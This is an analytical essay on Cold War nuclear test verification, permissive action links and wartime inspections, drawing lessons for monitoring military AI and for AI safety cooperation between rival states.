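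A seismometer records ground motion. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. Location and depth also help distinguish them. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, notes that over 90% of Soviet tremors were too deep or in the wrong place to be nuclear tests.

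The power of an explosion, called its yield, is harder to establish. Seismologists first calculate a magnitude m from the earliest waves to arrive:

m = log(A/T) + C

A is the height of the largest wave, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and C corrects for distance. They then work out the yield q, in kilotons, from

m = a + b log q + s

The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield, and s corrects for the rock under the test site. If the rock makes the waves arrive twice as high, m rises by 0.3, and an analyst who leaves out s overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/b). The United States kept its values secret, but assuming b is 0.8, this error would make a legal 150-kiloton explosion look like one of more than 350 kilotons.

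The American formula was based on tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits waves strongly. American analysts had known about the problem since 1965, when their formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska. They corrected for the rock in Kazakhstan, but Thomas Cochran, a physicist who campaigned for a test ban, told the Senate that their correction was wrong. Cochran (1990) writes in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that this error explains why the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

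Random error added to the confusion. If a method has an uncertainty factor of two, a reading of 150 kilotons means there is a 95 percent chance that the true yield is between 75 and 300 kilotons. When a state tests right at the limit, about half of the readings will be above it. OTA counted about 10 readings above the limit among more than 200 Soviet tests, and the same methods put about as many American tests over it.

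### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group that had never done seismology. In late May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place three seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site and three around the American site in Nevada. Cochran ran the American side and recruited seismologists from universities.

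Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and was urging Reagan to do the same. According to Amramina and Pilipenko's *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (2018), he saw the project as a way to show he was serious. The Soviet defence ministry and the ministry in charge of nuclear weapons both opposed monitoring agreements with Washington. The American government took no position but approved an export licence for the instruments in record time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification*. Cochran admitted before the team left that stations outside the Soviet Union could already detect small explosions. The new stations were meant to show how the two countries could enforce a ban.

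The stations formed a triangle, each 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site. Americans from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and the University of Nevada worked there with Soviet colleagues from the Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow. By early 1987 the Americans were running one station and the Soviet scientists the other two. The Americans could choose where to put their instruments and received geological data, but they could not enter the test site.

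The Soviet team had a harder time in the United States. Three seismologists came in November 1986 to choose matching sites, but the State Department refused to let them into Nevada, so they chose from documents. Their stations opened in early 1988. Soviet officials could be just as defensive. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, censors cut articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals in Soviet libraries, including articles that argued there had been none.

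After an American test in early February 1987, Gorbachev declared himself free to resume testing. That month the Soviet authorities told the American scientists to switch off their equipment for at least three days. Cochran had personally asked Gorbachev to let it run but was refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* shows 16 underground Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk in 1987 and none in 1986.

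The Soviet authorities could not keep the tests secret, since in 1985 an array of instruments in Norway had clearly recorded a quarter-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk from 3,800 kilometres away. Cochran suspected that the Soviets did not want Americans to measure the yields precisely. While the moratorium lasted, the stations could reveal only whether someone had broken it, so they posed no risk to a Soviet government that was observing it. Once testing resumed, the same instruments would have collected information about the weapons being tested.

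### The chemical explosions of September 1987

In the first week of September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three chemical explosions of 10 or 20 tonnes in the region, one of them on the test site. They wanted to measure how sensitive the stations were and how well the rock carried high-frequency waves. They also wanted to compare chemical explosions with nuclear ones and with earthquakes (Cochran, 1989, *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences...*). They knew the size, place and time of each explosion, so they could check their readings against these values, and the chemical explosives contained no nuclear secrets.

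An instrument 255 kilometres away clearly recorded a 10-tonne explosion, one fifteen-thousandth of the treaty limit, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time. Soviet seismologists could use such records to locate an explosion to within 3 to 5 kilometres. The project also found that waves from Semipalatinsk should be more than twice as high as those from an equal explosion in Nevada, which helped explain the supposed violations.

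Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that three stations were practically enough to monitor a moratorium at either site. That is reasonable for a known site, but a country could cheat by testing elsewhere and muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity. OTA estimated that this could weaken low-frequency seismic waves by a factor of up to 70, but high-frequency ones by a factor of only 7 to 10. Most experts believed that a good network inside the Soviet Union, with strict rules on testing, could monitor a limit of about 5 kilotons. OTA saw no convincing evidence that anyone could reliably distinguish muffled tests below 1 or 2 kilotons from small earthquakes and mining blasts.

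### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments preferred different methods of measuring yields. The Soviet Union favoured seismometers, and the United States wanted a system called CORRTEX, in which technicians drill a second hole a few metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and electronics at the surface record how fast the cable gets shorter. The speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock give the yield.

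| | Seismometers | CORRTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the instruments | Up to thousands of kilometres away | A few metres from the bomb |
| Uncertainty near 150 kilotons | A factor of 2 in official practice, about 1.3 after calibration | A factor of about 1.3 |
| Small tests | Measurable, with more uncertainty | Limited use |
| Secret tests | Detectable, if not too small or well muffled | Useless, because the host must admit the team beforehand |

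Reagan had invited Soviet observers to see CORRTEX in April 1986, a month before the NRDC signed its agreement (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The Soviet government said in 1987 that it would reconsider its opposition to on-site measurements if they revealed nothing about a bomb's construction or composition. At the Washington summit that December, the two sides agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which they would try both methods on one nuclear explosion in each country.

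The agreement for the experiment ran to 105 pages. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes 45 Soviet staff living in a government settlement on the Nevada site. Americans needed an invitation to go inside the orange fence around the Soviet trailers. A second fence, with signs warning of deadly force, protected the cables from the Soviet instruments to the bomb. Each side could search the other's luggage, and in July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, soil and rock from their test site in crates belonging to three Americans. The three were not allowed back, but the experiment went ahead.

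The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Before the explosions, each side gave the other the yields of five earlier tests and rock cores from its site. This was the first time American officials had seen Soviet yields. NRDC's seismologists recorded the explosions from their own stations. In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) used recordings from four of these stations, all within 750 kilometres of the Soviet explosion, to calculate a yield of 118 kilotons.

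Outsiders could not compare this figure with the official measurements. Cochran complained in July 1990 that the American administration still classified them, although the Soviet government had no objection to their release. The Soviet government already had the measurements, so the secrecy only kept them from independent scientists. Analysts in both governments could still use them to improve their corrections for the rock. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, specialists on both sides concluded that no test at Semipalatinsk had ever broken the limit.

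A new protocol of June 1990 permitted both methods. It also gave the United States data from three Soviet seismic stations, including two, at Arti and Obninsk, that the NRDC and the Academy had set up after leaving the Semipalatinsk area. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes ratification to the success of the joint experiment. Van der Vink and Paine argue instead that the dispute over verification had mostly been a pretext, because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing and feared that ratification would lead to a total ban.

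Paine, like Cochran, worked for the NRDC, which wanted a total test ban. But Frank Gaffney, who had been responsible for nuclear arms control policy at the Pentagon, supports their account. He wrote in 1988 that "the more time wasted" on monitoring techniques irrelevant to a total ban, the easier it would be to stave off demands for one. On the day of the Nevada explosion, Reagan said in a statement that the United States had to go on testing (Reagan Library, 1988).

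By then, both countries had kept to the limit for 14 years and about 500 tests without inspectors. This was easy because they had been free to test new warheads at full power until 1976, and the Americans had tested designs at two to seven times the limit.

### A warhead on a Soviet cruiser

The NRDC and the Soviet Academy next tried to detect a nuclear warhead aboard a ship. Nuclear cruise missiles on ships are hard to limit because they can look just like conventional ones. On 5 July 1989, off Yalta in the Black Sea, American physicists placed a radiation detector on a launch tube of the Soviet cruiser Slava. The tube held a cruise missile with a nuclear warhead.

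Each isotope of uranium and plutonium gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies. The detector's germanium crystal measured those energies precisely enough to tell isotopes apart. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. They estimated that the same equipment could have identified both from about 4 metres away.

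They also concluded that such an inspection does not reveal the details of a warhead's design. The readings still contain more than a yes-or-no answer. In principle, the relative strength of the gamma rays can indicate the mixture of isotopes, and the weakening of the low-energy rays can give clues about what surrounds the isotopes. A government that considers even this too revealing can require an information barrier.

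Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (2009) report in *The Black Sea Experiment* that the Soviet navy also detected the warhead with a neutron detector carried by a helicopter. Neither method was tested against a navy that was trying to hide something. The launcher stood above deck without shielding, and everyone knew that it contained a warhead.

The American government agreed in December 1987 to joint experiments on verifying nuclear cruise missiles on ships. Cochran wrote in 1989 that it had done nothing to carry them out and had opposed the Black Sea experiment. The START treaty of 1991 did not limit these missiles, and the two governments only declared how many they planned to deploy. The Slava, later renamed Moskva, has since sunk in the Black Sea, according to Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026).

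### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists had meanwhile been working together in Geneva with much less publicity. From 1976 the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from many countries on both sides of the Cold War, worked out how national seismic stations could share their records through common data centres. It tested its ideas in large international exercises in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Negotiators built much of this work into the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

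Daley takes the group as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement. However, its task was easier than most verification because members could exchange earthquake records without showing anyone a weapon. The group also could not decide for governments how reliable monitoring had to be. OTA observed in 1988 that the acceptable level of uncertainty is a political judgement, because it depends on what a government hopes to gain from a treaty. The United States signed the 1996 treaty but has never ratified it.

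### Whether the scientists or Gorbachev made the difference

The order of events counts against Amramina and Pilipenko's claim that the scientists achieved what politicians could not. Gorbachev stopped testing nine months before the NRDC signed an agreement. The Academy could hardly have admitted foreigners against the wishes of two powerful ministries without the leadership's support, and when Gorbachev wanted the instruments off, they were switched off. The seismologists whom Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed also said that specialists had known most of the results beforehand, so new data cannot explain much of the change in policy.

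But the scientists did change the argument over inspections. American officials had long blamed the lack of progress on Soviet refusal to allow them. After July 1986, there were American instruments in Kazakhstan, while the State Department was keeping Soviet seismologists out of Nevada. The American government took over funding the stations in 1988, and the treaty protocol later included two of them. Two years of experience with foreign seismologists plausibly also made Soviet officials more willing to let CORRTEX teams near a bomb, though this is hard to prove.

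The NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences also ran the Black Sea Experiment, which worked just as well technically as their monitoring at the test sites. But Washington did not want a verified limit on sea-launched cruise missiles, and none followed. The scientists probably affected the content of the test ban protocol and perhaps its timing, but Gorbachev's policy made an agreement possible. CORRTEX, the method used to measure explosive yield in the Joint Verification Experiment, came from the American weapons laboratories, so the two governments might well have held that experiment without the NRDC.

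The Semipalatinsk site closed after two tests there accidentally released radioactive material in 1989 and a protest movement grew in Kazakhstan. The last test took place that October, and the Kazakh government shut the site in 1991.

American officials also controlled which of their own scientists could take part in unofficial work. Cochran and Paine (1992) told the Senate that the Department of Energy had tried to keep weapons laboratory experts away from joint workshops on dismantling warheads. It relented only in December 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed.

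### What carries over to AI

Seismometers in Norway can detect an underground nuclear test without the tester's cooperation. Offensive AI systems give off no comparable signal. Outsiders can watch the large data centres used for training, but a finished attack program may need only a few ordinary computers to run.

Calibration would also be harder for AI. The correction for the rock under Semipalatinsk stays the same from year to year, but the relation between compute and a model's capabilities changes whenever researchers find a more efficient training method. Daley warns that a permitted training run could then produce what the limit was supposed to prevent.

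Engineers could run a test modelled on the chemical explosions of 1987. The two neighbouring states at war in the first section could build a replica of a power grid's control network and release harmless programs into it, to check whether their monitoring tools detect one that reaches the hospital supply. Neither side would have to reveal the security flaws that its real attack program uses. The results would be less informative than the seismologists' were, because chemical and nuclear explosions send waves through the same rock, while a real attack program may not behave like a test program.

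Daley recommends that government agencies, AI laboratories and chip makers test what monitoring systems can detect and what sensitive information they reveal, starting with separate exercises in each country if necessary. He wants short cycles because AI changes too fast for another two-decade effort. He also points out that monitoring becomes more dangerous to the inspected state as analysis improves, because an enemy can keep the data and learn more from it later.

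When the Soviet authorities told the American seismologists to switch off their instruments in 1987, they also revealed that a test was coming, which did little harm in peacetime. In a war, an army that switched off the monitoring of its attack software would warn the enemy of an attack, but if it left the monitoring on, it might show the enemy how the attack worked.

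## Sharing nuclear weapon locks with a rival

The American seismometers in Kazakhstan stayed on only while the Soviet authorities had nothing to hide. Rivals can also cooperate without giving each other access to their weapons. One can explain how it keeps its own weapons from going off without an order, and the other can copy the idea. American officials have had to decide whether to share the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code, and related safety devices. They shared some of this technology with the Soviet Union and later with Russia, but refused to share it with China and Pakistan.

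### How a permissive action link works

The first permissive action links (PALs) were meant to stop allies from using American nuclear weapons without permission. Around 1960, an American inspection team found aircraft on runways in Germany and Turkey with working nuclear bombs on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only American control was a young sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

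The earliest locks were mechanical combination locks. They had three digits at first and later four, so that two people could each hold half of the code. Some locks blocked the space where a crew had to insert a firing component, and others covered the arming mechanism. A thief with tools and enough time could probably have removed them.

A 1961 design put the lock in a small receiver deep inside the bomb, with a cable running to a socket that the crew could reach. Until the right code came through the cable, a switch in the receiver interrupted the arming circuits, so the bomb could not build up the charge that sets off its detonators. Anyone who wanted to wire around the switch had to take the bomb apart first. The United States Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes such devices as supplements to administrative controls, so guards and orders remained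 in place.

A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values. If each try takes five seconds, a thief can try them all in about 14 hours. Later locks therefore disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. With a hypothetical limit of five tries, a thief has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code and a 1 in 200 billion chance of guessing a twelve-digit code, the length used in the most recent type publicly described.

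A thief who cannot guess the code will try to get around the lock. Engineers at the Livermore weapons laboratory began working on ways to prevent this in 1961, and by 1964 they had shown that a weapon could disable itself when someone tampered with its lock. In later PALs this protection extends through the weapon, and after an attempted bypass only the factory can make the weapon usable again. The exact designs are still secret, but an engineer who explains a modern PAL may therefore have to explain a good deal about the warhead around it.

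A good lock can still be badly used. At American missile silos, the secret unlock code was for a time eight zeros.

### Why help an enemy lock its weapons

A PAL on a Soviet missile would have made it harder for a rogue officer or a thief to fire it, and the likely target would have been an American city. It would not have stopped Soviet leaders from attacking the United States. Those leaders had their own reason to install one, since it would have protected them against their own officers. This makes a PAL very different from a limit on testing, because a recipient that wants the device for its own sake has little reason to cheat, and the state that shares it has much less need of inspectors.

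The main objection is that a state with safer weapons may take more risks with them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research institute, notes that US policymakers saw this as a reason to refuse Pakistan the locks, fearing that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. The American armed forces had reacted to the locks in much the same way. They resisted them for years, then accepted them because they could spread out locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them.

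Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much the recipient's behaviour changes. Suppose a state keeps 10 warheads ready for use, and a lock cuts the risk of an unauthorised launch from each by 80%. If the state then feels safe enough to keep 40 ready, the total risk still falls by a fifth, but if it keeps 60 ready, the risk rises by a fifth. Nobody outside Pakistan's government could have known in advance which case was closer to the truth.

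### Ding's explanation and his four cases

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) why the United States helped some rivals with nuclear safety and security but refused others. He distinguishes basic technologies from complex ones. An official can explain a basic idea in a speech or short document. A complex device also requires unwritten know-how, such as how to fit it into a particular warhead and which test results to trust. Engineers pass this on mostly by working together, which reveals information about the weapon. Ding therefore expects states to share complex devices only when their engineers have an established working relationship.

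**The Soviet Union, 1961 to 1963.** The United States shared basic ideas about safety and security, including the principle of the PAL. In December 1962, for instance, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites Ding's work for the point that early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about weapons. It is uncertain how much the Soviet Union used the information. According to one American account, it never had PALs and relied on people watching other people, but a former Soviet general has implied that it had some technical controls.

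**China, 1990 to 1999.** The United States withheld complex lock technology, although China had wanted it for years. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, gives a first-hand account in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He writes that Chinese specialists asked for help with permissive action links (PALs) when Harold Agnew, by then retired from Los Alamos, visited their test site in 1982. Agnew took the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it, which Agnew thought very short-sighted. The legal argument was weak, because the treaty's ban on assistance covers states without nuclear weapons, and the treaty counts China as a nuclear-weapon state.

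By 1994, Hecker's laboratory had concluded that China kept its warheads safe mainly through careful procedures. An accidental detonation at one point in a warhead's explosives could apparently cause a nuclear explosion. Chinese scientists wanted to work on weapons safety, but the State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised it. Most officials in Washington worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea.

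In its 1999 Cox Report, a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. A few years later China offered to resume contact if the United States stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and the exchange never resumed. Hecker and his colleagues had suspected as early as 1994 that China had obtained help with PALs from Russia instead.

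**Pakistan, 1998 to 2003.** Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists might seize one. They helped with guards and equipment but withheld complex permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more serious obstacle here because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power. Officials also feared revealing too much about American warheads. The Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. It would have been hard to disprove this without showing them how the whole device worked, which American officials wanted to avoid.

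**Russia, 1994 to 2007.** The United States shared complex safety and security technology with Russia under an agreement on warhead safety signed in December 1994. Specialists from both sides had already worked together at the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, and Hecker first visited Los Alamos's Russian counterpart in 1992. The laboratories did basic physics together, which, in Hecker's experience, made it possible to move on to more sensitive subjects.

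### How far the cases support Ding

The Soviet case supports Ding's distinction well. A simple idea passed between the two countries around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, even though relations were very poor and their weapons engineers had almost no working relationship.

Comparing Russia with China is less conclusive, because the two cases differed in more than the engineers' relationship. After the Soviet collapse, Washington feared losing track of Russian warheads and nuclear material, and it had no comparable fear about China. Russia was also a nuclear peer of the United States, so it had less to gain than China from anything the Americans accidentally revealed. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, compared with about 45 for China.

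Hecker also describes earlier contact between Chinese and American weapons scientists, which complicates the explanation. Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos in 1988, and a group from Los Alamos saw the Chinese test site in 1990. Ding could fairly answer that these visits were not joint work, which began only in 1997. But joint projects started late and covered narrow subjects because officials in Washington wanted it that way. The lack of a working relationship was therefore partly a result of political distrust, which makes it hard to treat as a separate cause of the refusal.

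Sceptics of cooperation can also find support in Hecker's account. He thinks Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories organised research, and that China later rebuilt its own weapons complex along similar lines. So China gained unwritten know-how even though the Americans shared no weapon locks (PALs). Hecker still considers the cooperation right, because it improved the protection of Chinese nuclear material and gave Americans insight into the Chinese programme that they have since lost. In 1999, an official panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained warhead information through espionage, but it advised against giving up scientific contacts.

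### Which AI safety research rivals could share

Finding an AI equivalent of the PAL requires asking which technical knowledge is safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers including two from RAND, identify four risks when rivals at peace cooperate on AI safety research.

Joint research may make AI more capable everywhere. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer but also more useful. The work may help the rival more than the state that shares it. It may also expose secrets that aren't about AI, since studying how AI could attack a country's computer networks requires detailed knowledge of those networks. A partner may also use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

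The group rated these risks for four areas of research.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and research software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
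| Evaluations of what AI systems can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents or standards for protecting AI models from theft. They score best because most of their content is already common knowledge. States can still shape them to their own advantage, as some have done with technical standards.

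Verification research is well suited to cooperation between rivals because a tool that confirms a claim about an AI system does not make the system more capable. The two sides can also agree in advance on what the tool may show. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. Each side is also more likely to trust a tool it helped build. A rival could still build in a weakness that later lets it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

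Evaluations are riskier to share than nuclear weapon locks because the best ways of finding out what a model can do often also make it perform better. When researchers found that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers, developers built the instruction into some products.

The ratings are preliminary judgements and leave out the benefits of each kind of cooperation. They also average over broad fields, so the same rating covers tools as different as one for checking how much compute a company used and one for checking a military attack program. For the latter, "minimal to moderate" exposure of secrets is probably too optimistic, given the trade-off between transparency and security.

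### RAND's advice to avoid technical matters

In a January 2025 commentary, RAND advised American officials to be more cautious with China. It thought it safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss risk management, incident reporting, thresholds at which a system becomes too dangerous, and experience of running safety institutes. RAND argued that much safety research has two uses. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train the model to help with them. Research into how models work internally, meant to show that they are safe, has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

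RAND concedes that China's researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but it thinks a lead of even a few months could matter. It also thinks Americans could learn from China, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required some form of incident reporting.

The two positions overlap on protocols but disagree about verification research. RAND concludes from the history of PALs that experts should meet now so that governments can cooperate later. But if Ding is right, a complex device needs engineers who have already solved technical problems together, and meetings about risk management would not give them that experience.

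The Chinese nuclear case suggests that talks limited to safe subjects could miss the people who design weapons. After Washington imposed such limits, contacts shifted largely to civilian institutes. A former head of China's weapons laboratory told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters. The State Department had chosen a topic outside the warhead designers' main work. Talks on reporting AI incidents might likewise reach regulators in Beijing but nobody who writes targeting software. They would still help prevent misunderstandings, at little risk.

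The two countries now have few such contacts to build on. Hecker describes military and technical cooperation in the nuclear field as essentially nonexistent. In July 2026, experts met unofficially near Beijing to discuss nuclear security. NTI, an American foundation that works to reduce nuclear risks, helped organise the dialogue because official engagement had broken down (NTI, 2026).

### A lock on an AI weapon

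Engineers in one of the two neighbouring states at war could build a lock that prevents an AI system from attacking until a person has approved the target. The targeting software proposes a target, an area and a time limit. An officer checks the proposal at a separate terminal and approves it with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The weapon contains a chip that the targeting software cannot alter. This chip closes the switch that powers the fuse only after it has verified the signature and checked that the time limit has not passed.

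The signature would be harder to misuse than a PAL code, which unlocks a bomb whatever the target. The signature is valid for only one target and one period, so an enemy who intercepts it cannot use it for anything else. A digital attack has no fuse to cut off, so the engineers could instead encrypt the destructive part of the program and release the key on approval. Once the key is released, the lock has no further effect.

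| Part of the lock | What the designers could explain to the enemy | What they would have to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The mathematics, which is public and stays secure if the enemy knows it | The secret keys |
| Approval | That two officers must sign, and that approvals expire | Who signs, where the terminals are, and how long approval takes |
| Chip and switch | That a separate chip interrupts the firing circuit | Its exact position and its protection against tampering |
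| Radio link | That approvals travel in a standard format | The frequencies, and what the weapon does when the link fails |
| Targeting software | The form in which it proposes a target | What it recognises, and the model weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour |

The middle column describes basic technology in Ding's sense. The designers could explain it in a short paper, and the enemy's engineers could build their own version from their own parts. That would largely remove the fear of a foreign off switch, although the engineers would still have to check the design for a deliberate flaw. The right column describes complex technology, which nobody could share safely during a war.

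The radio link is the biggest problem, because if a drone needs approval just before it strikes, an enemy who knows this can disarm it by jamming the link. Armies adopted AI guidance in Ukraine largely to escape jamming, so they would be unlikely to accept such a lock. They could instead approve an area and a time period before launch, but the software would still choose the target, as it reportedly does when Ukraine sends Hornet drones to search a distant area.

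Speed is another difficulty. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A single officer working all 24 hours to approve them would have had less than a minute and a half for each. An officer under that pressure may approve everything, and the lock would then give almost no protection.

It is also less clear that an army at war would want its enemy to have the lock. An unauthorised nuclear launch would be a catastrophe for the country it hit, but an unauthorised drone strike would be one of thousands of strikes in a war. Some malfunctioning weapons hit the enemy's own troops, and advice that prevents those malfunctions makes the enemy's army stronger.

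The case for sharing locks is stronger for attacks on the power grid. These attacks are rare and take a long time to prepare, so an officer has hours to check one. A mistaken attack could cut power to hospitals and provoke a similar attack in return. Each army also has its own reason to prevent software from starting such an attack without an order. An army that installs the lock for that reason needs less monitoring, which matters because proving to an enemy that the lock is installed would be much harder than explaining how it works.

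## Inspections during war in Syria, the Black Sea and Iran

An army could prove that its attack software contains a lock only by letting inspectors examine the software, and in wartime the enemy would want to know everything they saw. Inspectors have nevertheless worked during wars. In Syria, they oversaw the removal of a large stock of chemical weapons while the shelling continued, and near Istanbul, Russian and Ukrainian officials searched grain ships together. In Iran, however, the bombing of June 2025 ended most of the nuclear inspections that the country had accepted in peacetime.

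### What the Geneva Conventions allow

Enemies may make agreements with each other while they fight. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 call these "special agreements". *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* locates the rules for them in Article 6 of the first three Conventions and Article 7 of the fourth, which protects civilians. States may make such an agreement on any matter they think needs separate rules, as long as they do not reduce the protection the Conventions already give. *Article 6* (2021), a chapter of the Red Cross commentary on the Conventions, notes that ceasefires and peace agreements are only the best-known examples. Under Article 3 of all four Conventions, the two sides in a civil war should also try to bring more of the Conventions' rules into force through special agreements.

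The Conventions include a model agreement on hospital zones that provides for inspectors. A state that recognises an enemy's hospital zone may demand that special commissions check it, and the commissions' members may enter at any time and live there. Two governments at war could therefore lawfully agree on a limit, and on inspections, to protect the power supply of hospitals.

None of the three arrangements was based on these articles. The mission in Syria relied on the Chemical Weapons Convention and a UN Security Council order, the grain inspections on shipping safety rules, and the inspections in Iran on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

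### Removing Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed more than a thousand people. The United States threatened to bomb the forces of President Bashar al-Assad, who denied responsibility. On 14 September, the United States and Russia, Assad's main ally, presented a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

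The United States and Russia, rivals at peace with each other, drew up the plan, and the Syrian rebels had no part in it. In the OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), the two governments said they had agreed on an estimate of the amount and type of weapons, which they could compare with the list they expected from Syria within a week. By November, inspectors were to visit all declared sites and Syria was to destroy its production equipment. Everything else had to be eliminated by mid-2014.

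The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which monitors compliance with the Convention, adopted detailed rules on 27 September. The Security Council made them binding a few hours later in *Resolution 2118* (2013). Syria had to keep inspectors safe, admit them to "any and all sites", and let them speak to anyone they had reason to consider important. Any member of the Convention could name further sites for the OPCW to inspect.

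The OPCW also had to pass Syria's declarations to all members of the Convention within five days, under confidentiality rules. These members included the United States and other governments that were helping the rebels. Assad could accept this fairly easily, because information about weapons he was about to lose had little military use for his enemies. An army that keeps its weapons under an agreed limit would reveal much more useful information by declaring them.

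If Syria broke the rules, the Council was to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force. But the Council would have had to vote on those measures, and Russia could have vetoed them. The OPCW also stated in its decision that the arrangement "does not create any precedent for the future".

An advance team of 19 OPCW and 16 UN staff reached Damascus on 1 October. Two mortar shells had landed near their hotel a few hours earlier. On 6 October, Syrian workers began using torches and angle grinders to cut up missile warheads, bombs and mixing equipment while the inspectors watched.

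In the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General*, Ban Ki-moon explained that Syria would destroy its chemical weapons and protect the inspectors, the OPCW would verify the destruction, and the UN would handle transport, coordinate security and talk to opposition groups. Ban planned for about 100 staff and a support base in Cyprus, so that only essential staff had to be in Syria. He warned that they would have to cross active front lines and areas held by armed groups hostile to the mission. By late October, the joint mission had 26 OPCW experts and 50 UN staff, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*.

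The inspectors reached 21 of the 23 sites on Syria's list by the November deadline, as International Business Times reported. The other two were too dangerous to visit. By then Syria had destroyed its declared production equipment.

Removing the chemicals took longer. Syrian forces brought the first load to the port of Latakia on 7 January 2014, and commercial ships from several countries carried the chemicals out. Most went to the Cape Ray, an American ship equipped for hydrolysis, which breaks a chemical down by reacting it with water. The crew treated mustard gas and an ingredient of sarin at sea, according to Israel National News' *UN chemical weapons experts in Syria*. In early June, 7.2% of the declared material was still at one site that fighting had cut off. That material left Syria on 23 June.

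The crew of the Cape Ray finished in August, about seven weeks after the deadline, and the joint mission closed on 30 September. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission reported that twelve production facilities were still standing. A company in Texas did not destroy the last declared chemicals, 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, until around the start of 2016. NDTV gives the total removed from Syria as 1,300 tonnes.

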